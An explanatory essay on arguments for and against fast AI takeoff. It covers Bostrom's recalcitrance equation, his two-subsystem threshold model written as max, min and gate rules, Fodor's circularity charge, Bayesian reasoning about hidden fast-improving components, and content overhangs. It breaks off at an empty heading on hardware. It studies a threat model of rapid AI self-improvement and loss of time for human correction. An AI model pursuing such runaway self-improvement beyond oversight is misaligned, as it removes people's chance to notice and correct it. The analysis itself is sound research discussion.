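# Arguments for and against fast AI takeoff: thresholds, discontinuity and the charge of circularity

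## What do "fast takeoff" and "discontinuity" mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The idea that this period could be short goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far surpass even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile" enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes this condition when quoting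 the passage, but Yudkowsky (2013) omits it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

Good gave a reason to expect a feedback loop but did not show how fast it would run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, treated this as the open question, asking whether a system that uses its gains in intelligence to improve itself further gets sustained returns. He also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup. For example, the economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy that runs scanned human brains as software and doubles within months, although nothing in it is smarter than a person.

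In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He did not rule out a slow takeoff, but thought a fast or moderate one more likely.

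Speed matters because it determines how long people have to notice what is happening, correct their mistakes and respond. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* rates a slow takeoff as more likely to end well than a fast one. A slow takeoff is still not safer in every respect, because weaker AI would have disrupted economies and societies before superhuman systems arrived.

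### Optimization power, recalcitrance and crossover

Bostrom reasoned about takeoff with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. With an optimization power of 10 and a recalcitrance of 5, intelligence rises by 2 units in each period. Doubling the optimization power or halving the recalcitrance raises this to 4. The equation is true by definition, so a forecast also needs claims about how optimization power and recalcitrance will change as AI nears and passes human level.

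Bostrom expected the difficulty of improving AI to stay level or fall. Some other ways of raising intelligence are hard. Better diet and public health meet steeply diminishing returns, and enormous effort to improve organisations makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year. AI could be easier. A project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware, and a machine that reads quickly might absorb much of what people have written. If researchers lacked only one key insight, finding it could set off rapid gains. Bostrom also thought observers might overestimate the difficulty. He illustrated this with his two-subsystem model, in which a general subsystem adds nothing until it outperforms a specialised one.

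A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* doubted that the hardware and the text would still be unused when AI reached human level, because developers would probably have to use every easy source of improvement to get there. The commenter was largely right about text, since developers trained language models on much of the public internet while those models were still far below human level at most work.

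That makes optimization power matter more. Bostrom expected it to rise in two stages. Success at around human level would attract interest and money, and later the AI would do much of the work itself. He used "the crossover" for the point after which the system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from other people's work on it. His illustrative curve places the crossover after human level and before the point where one system matches the combined intellect of humanity.

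Feedback begins well before crossover, but it can be very weak. In an example from *Superintelligence 6*, Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Google would reach crossover only if its staff relied almost entirely on Google's own products, so that a 10% improvement in those products made the staff close to 10% more productive.

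Bostrom's forecast requires two short intervals, one from human level to crossover and one from crossover to superintelligence. The guide reconstructs his reasoning in ten steps, including assumptions the chapter leaves unstated. The most controversial step, according to the guide, is that improvement before crossover will either already be explosive or soon lead to crossover. Recursive self-improvement cannot support that step if the AI does little of the work of improving itself before crossover.

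### Jumps, rates, durations and dates

Writers use "fast takeoff" for several things that don't always occur together. A jump in level is a leap in capability ahead of its past trend. In a change of rate, capability stays continuous but begins to grow at a different speed. Calendar speed is the time it takes to get from one level to another, whatever the shape of the curve. The start date is when the takeoff begins.

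An invented index of capability makes the difference plain. Let 14 stand for human level and 74 for far beyond it.

| Year | Steady progress | Change of rate | Jump in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| 4 | 18 | 26 | 36 |
| 5 | 20 | 42 | 38 |
| 6 | 22 | 74 | 40 |

At a steady 2 points a year, the index takes 30 years to rise from 14 to 74. In the third column, each yearly gain after year 2 is double the one before, and the same rise takes four years, though the index can still pass smoothly through every value in between. In the last column, the index jumps 20 points in a single year and then goes back to gaining 2 a year. It reaches 74 in year 23, which is 21 years after human level. The jump shortens the takeoff by nine years, but the takeoff is still slow by Bostrom's categories.

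If the rows are days instead of years, the third column shows a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, still without a jump. Adding twenty years to every date changes neither the shape of the takeoff nor its duration. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect his argument about the explosion.

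Yudkowsky describes a physical process with a change of rate, the first human-made critical fission reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in stages. After each of the early stages the neutron level rose and then settled. After the last, a further twelve inches, it kept climbing and doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. That makes fourteen doublings, a factor of about 16,000, and at no point did the neutron level have to leap. (Yudkowsky adds that he does not mean the pile as an analogy for AI.)

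Much of the confusion comes from the word "slow". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, popularized "slow takeoff" as a name for a smooth takeoff. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth takeoff may well be quicker in calendar time, because useful intermediate systems would exist earlier and could speed up later work. Writers who use the terms for calendar time also draw the lines in different places. A six-month takeoff is fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

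### Measuring a discontinuity

The research project AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability), defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes the level of some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. Its size is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate needed to produce the same gain. The ratings of chess programs, for example, jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth. The leap in the last column of the table is a nine-year discontinuity, because it is 18 points above a trend of 2 points a year.

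AI Impacts acknowledge that they use judgment to decide what the past trend was, and the table shows how much this choice can matter. If the trend is the straight line of the first two years, the third column ends 52 points above it, which equals 26 years of past progress. If the trend is instead the doubling of the later gains, year 6 is exactly on it. AI Impacts therefore do not count an intelligence explosion as strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though they grant that a strong enough loop would look much like one from outside. They also exclude measures that start at zero, because even an uninteresting change can then count as infinitely many years of progress, as when the first Xootr scooter raised the world's stock of Xootr scooters from zero to one.

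Christiano measures takeoff speed by growth in world economic output. By his definition, which AI Impacts and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* both quote, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before the first two-year doubling. Even this "slow" takeoff would be a drastic break with the past, since an economy growing by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, and doubling in four years requires growth of roughly 19% a year.

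Anyone can check the test against published statistics without agreeing on what intelligence is. But it measures AI's effects on output, which can lag far behind the technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but is too small a part of the economy to show up in total output until late. Suppose an AI sector starts at 1% of world output and grows twentyfold every year while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Total output rises by 19% in the first year and more than quadruples in the second. The economy doubles within a year with no four-year doubling before it, so the takeoff is not slow on Christiano's test, even though the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

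Another measure, closer to the technology itself, is the share of existing work that AI can do. Tom Davidson estimated that going from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them would take about three years, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. The essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, which discusses his model, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the one a millimetre away.

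### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

These measures don't specify which part of AI development is supposed to be sudden. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates two hypotheses that writers often treat as one. Under sudden emergence, AI systems stay mostly inconsequential for a long time, and then extremely capable ones appear all at once. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence*, which credits Garfinkel with the term, calls this a discontinuity "to (rather than from) AGI". In an explosive aftermath, general AI already exists, whether it arrived suddenly or gradually, and its abilities then increase very rapidly.

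Sudden emergence and an explosive aftermath can each happen without the other, so an argument against one hypothesis may not count against the other. If general intelligence sat at 30 on the invented index, the last column would show sudden emergence followed by an uneventful aftermath. The third column, with general intelligence at 14, shows a gradual arrival and then an explosion. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) discusses the "brain in a box" picture, in which a single, broadly capable system arrives in a world that earlier AI has hardly changed. That picture requires sudden emergence. Bostrom's categories measure takeoff from human level, so a fast takeoff in his sense is a claim about the aftermath. Christiano disagrees with believers in fast takeoff mostly about the years before. He expects weaker systems to have transformed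 the world by the time anyone builds a very powerful one.

The main texts of the dispute appeared over about ten years. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog in late 2008, and their exchange became a book in 2013. Both expected growth to become much faster, but they disagreed over how sudden, extreme and local the change would be. The book begins with Hanson's post of 12 November 2008, which considers tools that help to improve one another and remarks that favourable bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. In February 2018 Christiano published *Takeoff Speeds*, a defence of the gradual view, and AI Impacts set out its doubts about a discontinuity the same year. In December 2018 *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* attacked Bostrom's fast takeoff. The essay called it "simply absurd" to expect AI research to get from clearly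 sub-human to obviously superhuman systems in days or hours, because scientific and engineering projects do not move that quickly.

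## How does the two-subsystem threshold model work?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* first attacks Bostrom's two-subsystem model, arguing that the model assumes the rapid progress it is meant to prove. Bostrom described the model in a few sentences of prose. Writing it as an equation makes it easier to see which results come from its structure and which come from the speeds used as inputs.

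Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines an AI with two problem-solving subsystems. One has techniques for problems in a particular domain, and the other uses general reasoning to attempt any problem. While the general subsystem is weak, its solutions are always worse than the specialised ones, so it adds nothing to the system's overall performance. If developers apply a small amount of optimization power to the general subsystem, they may produce what Bostrom calls a "brisk rise" in its ability. At first the system as a whole gets no better, so its recalcitrance looks high. Once the general subsystem's solutions start to beat the specialised ones, the whole system improves as briskly as the general subsystem does. Recalcitrance has then plummeted, because the developers are still putting in the same effort.

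For example, a medical program might have hand-written rules for diagnosing lung disease and a general reasoner that is still learning biology. Doctors receive whichever diagnosis is better. As long as the rules give the better diagnosis, nobody outside the project can tell whether the reasoner is hopeless or nearly as good. Once the reasoner does better, doctors see every further improvement in it.

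Bostrom offers the two-subsystem model as one situation in which recalcitrance could be extremely low, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is. The model doesn't require the AI to improve itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes Bostrom's idea as a shift in modes of processing, after which AI systems use their general reasoning to improve themselves. That reading adds a feedback loop. Bostrom argues for such a loop later in the chapter, but in the two-subsystem passage optimization power stays constant.

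### The better of two answers

A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* describes the performance of Bostrom's system as the maximum of its two parts. Let D be the ability of the domain-specific subsystem, G the ability of the general one and P the performance of the whole. Then

P = max(D, G)

which means that P equals whichever of D and G is larger at the time.

In Bostrom's model, if D and G both change without leaps, so does P, because the two are equal at the moment G overtakes D. P's growth rate does change at that moment, from D's to G's. It cannot fall, because G has to be growing at least as fast as D to overtake it. P can leap only if G leaps, and only the part of that leap above D raises P. If G went from 8 to 40 overnight while D stood at 13, P would go from 13 to 40.

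Two cases with invented numbers show how much depends on G's growth rate. In both, D starts at 10 and gains 1 point a year, so D = 10 + t after t years, and G starts at 1. Bostrom's specialised subsystem doesn't improve, but slow improvement makes little difference. In the first case G doubles every year, so G = 2^t. G overtakes D during the fourth year, when G rises from 8 to 16 and D rises from 13 to 14. In the second case G grows by 3% a year with continuous compounding, so G = e^(0.03t).

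| | G doubles every year | G grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| G overtakes D after | 3.8 years | 174 years |
| Performance at that moment | 13.8 | 184 |
| Growth of the whole just before | 1 point a year | 1 point a year |
| Growth of the whole just after | 9.6 points a year | 5.5 points a year |
| Time from there to a tenfold gain | 3.3 years | 77 years |

In both cases, G's progress is invisible from outside for a long time, and then growth accelerates sharply at a threshold. In the second case, the growth rate of the whole system more than quintuples at the threshold, but the system still needs 77 years to become ten times as good. If a tenfold gain were the distance from human level to far beyond it, that would be a slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense. The same equation produces a fast takeoff if G doubles every hour. G then overtakes within four hours, and the tenfold gain takes a little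 over three more. The structure is the same in every case, and the growth rate assumed for G determines the speed after the threshold.

The fall in recalcitrance has the same explanation. Recalcitrance is optimization power divided by the rate of improvement. Suppose developers spend one unit of effort a year, nearly all of it on G. In the first case, the recalcitrance of the whole system is 1 just before the threshold and about 0.1 just after it. G's own recalcitrance was already about 0.1 before the threshold, and anyone could have found this out by testing G separately. The commenter in *Superintelligence 6* therefore objects that Bostrom has shown how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high, but not how low recalcitrance would come about.

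Yearly doubling on constant effort is also a strong assumption. G gains 1 point in the first year and 8 points in the fourth, so the effort needed per point must fall to one-eighth within three years. Bostrom's "brisk rise" doesn't specify the shape of the curve, and a brisk but steady rise would require a weaker assumption.

Describing growth in doublings also assumes a scale. Another commenter asks whether a computer is twice as intelligent if it extracts twice as many square roots in the same time, or more intelligent by a fixed amount if it can predict the folding of a slightly longer protein. Whether G's growth counts as exponential depends on the answer. The date on which G overtakes D does not. Neither does the factor by which the whole system speeds up at that moment, because a new scale multiplies the growth rates of D and G by the same amount at the point where they meet. On a scale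 where each doubling counts as one point, growth in the first case goes from about 0.1 points a year to 1, the same factor of 9.6.

A more serious simplification is that the general subsystem has only one specialised score to beat. An AI with many specialised skills has a threshold for each of them. Suppose the specialised programs for ten tasks stay at 10, 20 and so on up to 100, while G starts at 1 and doubles every year. G passes the first program after 3.3 years and the last after 6.6. The average score over the ten tasks is 55 in year 3, then 55.6, 58.6, 72.4 and 128 in the next four years. The average accelerates over several years until it grows at G's pace, rather than changing pace all at once. If G grows at 3% a year instead, it takes about 78 years to get from passing the first program to passing the last.

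The threshold might also never be reached. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* argues from computational complexity, the theory of how much computation a problem requires as it gets larger. For some practical problems, such as scheduling tasks, any general method probably needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each additional task doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can schedule only about ten more tasks in the same time. The commenter thinks it unlikely, though possible, that one general algorithm would beat every existing specialised one, but concedes that general-purpose solvers for hard problems had been very successful in practice over the previous decade. Large language models have since displaced specialised programs in much of translation and summarising, so a general system can overtake specialised ones in some domains.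 In Bostrom's model, how far ahead it then gets depends entirely on G.

### The weakest part and the gate

Many systems cannot choose their better part because they need both. A program that has to understand a question and then work out the answer will fail if it does either badly. In the strictest version of this,

P = min(D, G)

and the weaker part sets the performance of the whole. With the numbers of the first case, P doubles every year along with G for 3.8 years and then drops back to D's single point a year. The crossing slows the system down, which is the reverse of what happens in Bostrom's model. There is no hidden phase either, since every improvement in the weaker part shows up at once.

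Growth under the minimum rule can still be fast for a while. If D stood at 1,000, a G that doubled every year from 1 would keep the whole system doubling for almost ten years. Someone would first have to build a D that far ahead, and the growth would end when G caught up. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes an argument of this kind when it says that a superintelligent agent would need many interacting subsystems, any of which might slow the rest, and that getting them to work together would take a great deal of trial and error. (Amdahl's law, which covers processes in which only some of the steps get faster, is a milder form of the same limit.)

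A third way to combine parts is a gate. P is 0 until G reaches a threshold, and from then on P equals D. Suppose the threshold is G = 2 and, as before, D = 10 + t. If G doubles every year, the gate opens after one year and P jumps from 0 to 11. If G grows at 3% a year, the gate opens after 23 years and P jumps from 0 to 33. The slower G produces the larger jump because D has had longer to grow before the gate opens. After the jump, P gains 1 point a year.

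So a gate can turn slow progress into a sudden gain, which the maximum rule cannot do. Bostrom gives an example just before the two-subsystem passage. If human-level AI arrives late because programmers lack one key insight, he writes, finding that insight might take the AI from below human level to radically above it without stopping in between. He presents both passages as cases of very low recalcitrance, but the missing-insight example describes a jump in level, while the two-subsystem example describes a change in the rate of progress.

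Later arguments for a sudden takeoff often use gates. The wiki entry *Missing gear for intelligence* collects several versions in which a small final piece makes a large difference. In one, an AI with an IQ of 30 is useless for AI research, but an AI with an IQ of 35 can automate part of it. The entry also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that removing a few simple gears, 2% of a machine's mass, can reduce its performance by much more than 2%. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* also mentions a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is in place.

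*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses a possible threshold in human evolution. Human brains are anatomically similar to chimpanzee brains but three or four times as large. They grew gradually, yet only humans have reached the Moon. The explanation might be that many separate abilities each had to become good enough before they could work together. If so, AI systems could lag in one ability, such as long-term memory, and improve greatly in practice once developers supplied it.

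All of these arguments need D to grow while it is useless, which is hard to arrange. Evolution couldn't do it in the strict sense, because it can't favour a part that only becomes useful later. In another remark quoted in the wiki entry, Yudkowsky grants that evolution cannot literally have had a missing gear, since that would require a working machine built around the gear before the gear existed. The brains of early hominids were useful, so if they were behind a gate, it blocked only particular achievements, such as spaceflight. Engineers can plan ahead and build parts that don't work yet, but somebody has to keep funding them. If developers left D at 10 until the gate opened, the jump would be 10 points however long they had waited, and if they had built nothing, there would be no jump.

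Human writing is a D that people built for their own reasons. Bostrom describes a future AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer, and gets through the Library of Congress within weeks. Once an AI can understand what it reads, it can draw on centuries of accumulated text. The gain is sudden only if weaker systems get almost nothing out of that text. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* considers whether systems below human level might be unable to read at all, but notes that the sudden appearance of reading ability would then need explaining.

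AI Impacts discuss a version of the model with many skills. To replace a human driver, a car must be at least adequate at everything driving involves. By the time its worst skill is adequate, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when such cars go on sale. AI Impacts reply that the same effect should occur whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common and large discontinuities are rare, so the effect must usually be small. They also point out that a new technology can generally work alongside people before it is good enough to replace them. For example, a car that only warns its driver about bicycles would bring some of the safety improvement earlier, which leaves a smaller jump when cars replace drivers.

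The gate rule's leap from 0 also exaggerates the discontinuity, as the count of Xootr scooters did. AI Impacts argue that an important new ability would show up on some broader measure that has a history. Suppose older methods do the same work at a level of 10 and improve by half a point a year. When the slow gate opens after 23 years, they have reached about 21.5 and the new system enters at 33. The best available performance jumps by 11.5 points, which is 23 years of progress at the old rate. That is still a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. If older methods had improved as fast as D, there would be no discontinuity.

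Gates are also harder to predict. In Bostrom's model the threshold is D itself, so developers who test both subsystems in year 3 of the first case find scores of 13 and 8, and can work out that G will overtake within a year. In a gated system, developers may know exactly how good each part is without knowing how good the last one has to be. *If Anyone Builds It* takes this view of present AI, arguing that nobody understands intelligence well enough to say how near the thresholds are.

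The circularity objection has to be tested on each rule separately, because the rules differ on which part, if any, limits the whole system. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* says that Bostrom assumes very rapid progress in a "critical rate-limiting subsystem", meaning a part that holds back the whole. Under the minimum rule, that is the weaker part. Under the gate rule, it is G until G reaches the threshold. In Bostrom's own model, G holds nothing back. In year 2 of the first case, performance would stay at 12 whether developers deleted G or improved it by half. G sets the pace only after it has become the best part of the system.

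| Rule | What happens at the threshold | Premise that does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum: P is the larger of D and G (Bostrom's model) | The level is continuous, and growth switches from D's pace to G's | G is already improving fast when it overtakes |
| Minimum: P is the smaller of D and G | The level is continuous, and growth slows to D's pace once G has overtaken | None produces a burst; fast growth requires fast progress in the weaker part |
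| Gate: P is 0 until G reaches a threshold, then P = D | The level jumps from 0 to D, and growth then follows D's pace | D was built up while it was useless |

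## Does the threshold model assume the rapid progress it is meant to show?

Bostrom's model produces a fast takeoff only if the general subsystem is already improving very fast when it overtakes the specialised one. In *Critique of Superintelligence*, a five-part series posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018, James Fodor objects that Bostrom needed to show that improvement would be this fast and didn't. Fodor accepts that people will probably build superhuman AI, even if it takes a century, but he doubts that the final stage of progress would be quick.

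In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Fodor writes that Bostrom has merely "redescribed the fast takeoff scenario in a slightly more specific way". Fodor argues that Bostrom gives no reason to think it at all probable that the crucial subsystem would improve within hours or days. He similarly claims that each of Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff is plausible or relevant only to someone who already assumes that the takeoff, or some key part of it, is fast.

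The charge of circularity conflates two complaints. One is that the argument assumes its conclusion, which would be a flaw in its logic. The other is that it leaves a premise without evidence, a problem that later evidence might fix. Writing the argument out helps show which complaint applies.

### Where speed enters the argument

1. An AI has a specialised subsystem and a general one, and it performs as well as the better of the two.
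2. The general subsystem overtakes the specialised one when the AI is at about human level.
3. From then on, the AI improves at the general subsystem's pace. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
4. At that pace, the general subsystem gets from human level to far beyond it within hours or days.
5. Therefore the AI gets from human level to far beyond it within hours or days.

The argument is valid, and only premise 4 specifies a speed, which is a demanding one. If "far beyond human level" means ten times as good, the general subsystem has to double about every seven hours to get there in a day. That is about 1,200 times as fast as the yearly doubling in the earlier worked example, although Bostrom's phrase "brisk rise" could describe either rate. Bostrom's own conclusion covers moderate takeoffs as well as fast ones, and a takeoff that lasts a year requires a doubling only every 3.6 months.

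Premise 2 is also easy to overlook. Bostrom's description doesn't place the overtaking at human level, so a sudden acceleration right at that level is a further assumption. If the general subsystem overtakes the specialised one far below human level, the AI will have been improving at the new pace for some time before the takeoff begins, and everyone will have seen it. If this happens far above human level, the takeoff begins at the specialised subsystem's pace.

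### Circular or unsupported?

A circular argument has a premise that restates the conclusion, so nobody who doubts the conclusion could accept the premise. An example is the claim that a medicine works because it is effective.

Premise 4 comes close to assuming the rapid progress the model is meant to show. Once the general subsystem has overtaken the specialised one, the AI's performance is the general subsystem's performance. Saying that the general subsystem will become vastly superhuman in a day then describes the same rise in performance as saying that the AI will.

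Before the general subsystem overtakes the rest of the system, though, its capability and the whole system's follow separate curves. Developers could test the subsystem while it is still useless, find that its capability has doubled every seven hours since Monday, and predict that this will continue. They would then have evidence for a fast takeoff without having assumed one. A relay coach reasons in the same way when she predicts that her team will speed up on the last leg because its last runner is the fastest. Her prediction is informative, even though the team's speed on that leg is just the runner's speed, because she knows how fast the runner was in training.

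Premise 4 alone also doesn't imply the conclusion. Under the minimum rule, the general subsystem could improve enormously in a day while the AI as a whole barely changed, so someone could accept premise 4 and still reject a fast takeoff. Bostrom's model does more than restate the premise, because it adds a claim about how the parts combine.

So the two-subsystem argument is a valid conditional with an unsupported premise. An imagined case is enough to show that recalcitrance could be extremely low. But Bostrom's chapter also concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, and an imagined case is no evidence for that. Fodor is therefore right that evidence is missing. His complaint is limited to Bostrom's book, since he explains in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* that he discusses only the arguments Bostrom makes in it. Evidence from elsewhere could still support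 premise 4.

### Mistaking low recalcitrance for high

The best reply to Fodor's objection starts from an earlier comment, made in 2014 in *Superintelligence 6*, that the two-subsystem model shows only how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high. The commenter said the same of Bostrom's suggestion that people overlook improvement in systems that still seem stupid.

The commenter meant this as a criticism, but it points to a use for the model. The model can show why slow AI progress so far does not imply slow progress later, an inference many people make. In the earlier example, performance rises from 10 to 13 in three years, but that rise is evidence only about the specialised subsystem, so an outsider can't tell from it how fast the general subsystem is improving.

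Fodor uses this kind of reasoning himself. He rejects the missing-insight argument partly because AI research had made slow but steady progress for 60 years. (One reader replied that progress had seemed quite jumpy at times.) If a hidden component is possible, this record is weaker evidence than Fodor thinks. The model can therefore weaken an argument against fast takeoff even though one of its inputs is a speed. It can't show that takeoff would be fast, because a slow general subsystem would be just as hidden as a fast one.

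Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, puts numbers on this. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the component exists / chance of the evidence if it doesn't)

Suppose observers think there is a 5% chance that an AI contains a hidden component that is improving fast. They then see the AI's overall performance improve slowly. If overall progress would look the same with or without the hidden component, this observation gives them no reason to change their estimate, and the probability stays at 5%.

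An observer who had never considered hidden components might assume that a fast component would have shown up in overall progress 90% of the time, and so multiply the odds by 0.1, lowering the probability from 5% to about 0.5%. Bostrom's model corrects this mistake and restores the original 5%, but gives no reason to go higher.

Now suppose the developers test the components separately, with tests that would reveal a fast one 80% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the odds shrink to a fifth, 1 to 95, and the probability falls to about 1%. If the tests find a fast component, and they give false alarms 5% of the time, the odds grow sixteenfold and the probability rises to 46%.

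| What the observers learn | Chance of a hidden fast component |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| Overall progress is slow, and a hidden component would not have changed it | 5% |
| Overall progress is slow, and the observer wrongly assumes that a fast component would usually have shown | 0.5% |
| Separate tests find nothing | 1% |
| Separate tests report a fast component | 46% |

The starting figure of 5% is invented, and any real estimate depends on which past cases we compare AI with. Fodor compares it with other scientific and engineering projects, and argues that Bostrom can't dismiss these precedents on the grounds that a superintelligence would work faster, because people have to build the first one without such help.

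The reader who disputed Fodor's history also replied that such comparisons are extremely sensitive to the choice of reference class, the set of cases treated as similar. AI systems built for a single task had recently gone from below human level to above it quite quickly. Human intelligence might also have evolved much faster than an outside observer would have predicted from other animals, although it took vastly longer than weeks. The reader used these cases to show that historical parallels are complicated, not to claim that a fast takeoff is likely. The choice of reference class has a large effect on the result. If the observers start with a probability of 1%, tests that find nothing lower it to 0.2%, but if they start with 30%, the same tests lower it only to about 8%.

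### Short distances and short times

Fodor also calls Bostrom's argument about the spectrum of intelligence circular. Following Yudkowsky, Bostrom suggests that the difference between a dull person and a brilliant one, though it seems enormous to people, is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. An AI that reached the bottom of the human range might therefore pass the top soon afterwards. Fodor replies that a short distance doesn't imply a short time. The reader quoted above answers that any meaningful measure of distance in intelligence should correlate at least somewhat with the time needed to cross it, so the argument is still some evidence, though not decisive.

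The reader is right, but we need a speed to turn the distance into a time. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) illustrates a slow takeoff with an invented scale on which rats score 10, chimps 30, the "village idiot" 60, average people 100 and Einstein 200. If computers gain 2 points a year, an AI takes 25 years to get from rats to the village idiot and another 70 to reach Einstein.

Bostrom would object that this scale makes the human range far too wide. If Einstein scored 64, the AI would overtake him two years after the village idiot. For it to overtake him within a day of the village idiot at the same pace, the two men's scores would have to be less than one-hundredth of a point apart, while rats and chimps are 20 points apart. At a steady pace, AI could plausibly cross a narrow human range in a few years, but to cross it in hours, it would have to be improving much faster by then.

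A narrow human range can also make the rest of the takeoff longer, if most of the distance to superintelligence lies above Einstein. If a superintelligence is at 264 on the revised scale, an AI improving by 2 points a year would need a hundred years to get there from Einstein's 64. People would have little warning as AI went from the level of a dull person to that of a genius, but the takeoff as a whole would be slow.

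The spectrum argument isn't circular, because independent evidence could supply the speed of progress it leaves out. The record of AI progress is one source. Another commenter in *Superintelligence 6* proposed estimating how much computation evolution performed in each million years and comparing that with the abilities of the animals it produced. Complex animals have longer generations and smaller populations, so evolution had fewer trials as they appeared, yet intelligence probably rose faster. The commenter took this as a sign that machine intelligence would explode. Someone replied that other things may have changed too, such as how strongly natural selection favoured intelligence. Bostrom's argument doesn't become a forecast until someone settles questions like this.

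### Text that nobody has used

A component that improves tenfold every day can't stay hidden for long. Even if it starts at a millionth of the specialised subsystem's level, it catches up in six days. So unless it started from almost nothing, it could have been improving unnoticed only in the last few days of the sixty years of slow progress. A component that improves tenfold every three years could have stayed hidden for 18 years from the same starting point, so the warning about hidden components applies better to moderate takeoffs than to fast ones. A defender of fast takeoff has to explain why the component would suddenly start improving so quickly, and an overhang is one possible explanation.

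Bostrom's content overhang is the stock of human writing that an AI might read within weeks. Fodor objects that the time one AI takes to process its data matters less than the time developers take to get from that AI to a more capable one. Developers don't yet know how to build an AI that could become superintelligent just by reading, and fast reading won't solve that problem.

Others who doubt a discontinuity draw the same distinction. In a reply quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts says she usually uses "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the system before it, rather than a jump while a single system is in training. In a passage quoted by another reader of Fodor's essay, Christiano says machine-learning systems typically go from very poor to very good within days of training, but he considers this almost irrelevant to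 takeoff speed. A language model may go from gibberish to fluent prose in a few weeks, but if last year's model was nearly as fluent, the new one is only a small improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a related interval, the time one pass around the self-improvement loop takes (the "generation time"), as neglected but pivotal.

However, Fodor goes too far when he calls the content argument circular. Anyone can check how fast computers process text without believing in a fast takeoff. The doubtful premise is that the text will still be unused when AI reaches human level. That depends on what developers do, and developers of language models started using the text before AI reached that level.

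Suppose an AI would gain 40 points of ability from understanding all human writing. If five successive versions understand 10%, 25%, 50%, 80% and 100% of it, they gain 4, 6, 10, 12 and 8 points in turn. If the first four understand none of it and the fifth understands all of it, the fifth gains all 40 points at once. The writing and the reading speed are the same in both cases, so whether the gain is sudden depends on how understanding develops from one version to the next.

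An overhang can make an existing jump larger, but something else has to cause the jump. Supposing that weaker systems can't read at all therefore only pushes back the question of what causes it, as the commenter in *Superintelligence 6* who raised that possibility acknowledged.

Another commenter's defense of Bostrom doesn't depend on when the AI does its reading. Computers already have advantages over people in speed and memory, so an AI whose quality of thought reached human level would be superhuman overall from that moment. This may well be true, but it makes the start of the takeoff hard to identify and doesn't make progress any faster. The previous version would have had the same speed and memory with slightly worse thinking, and might already have outperformed people at many tasks.

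Some also doubt how much an AI could learn by reading. One of Fodor's readers suggested that data about a world without the AI in it may be much less useful to it than data from its own actions. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* likewise thought that real learning comes from practical experience and setbacks. If so, the AI can learn only part of what it needs by reading, and has to spend time acting to learn the rest.

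### Hardware that nobody has bought

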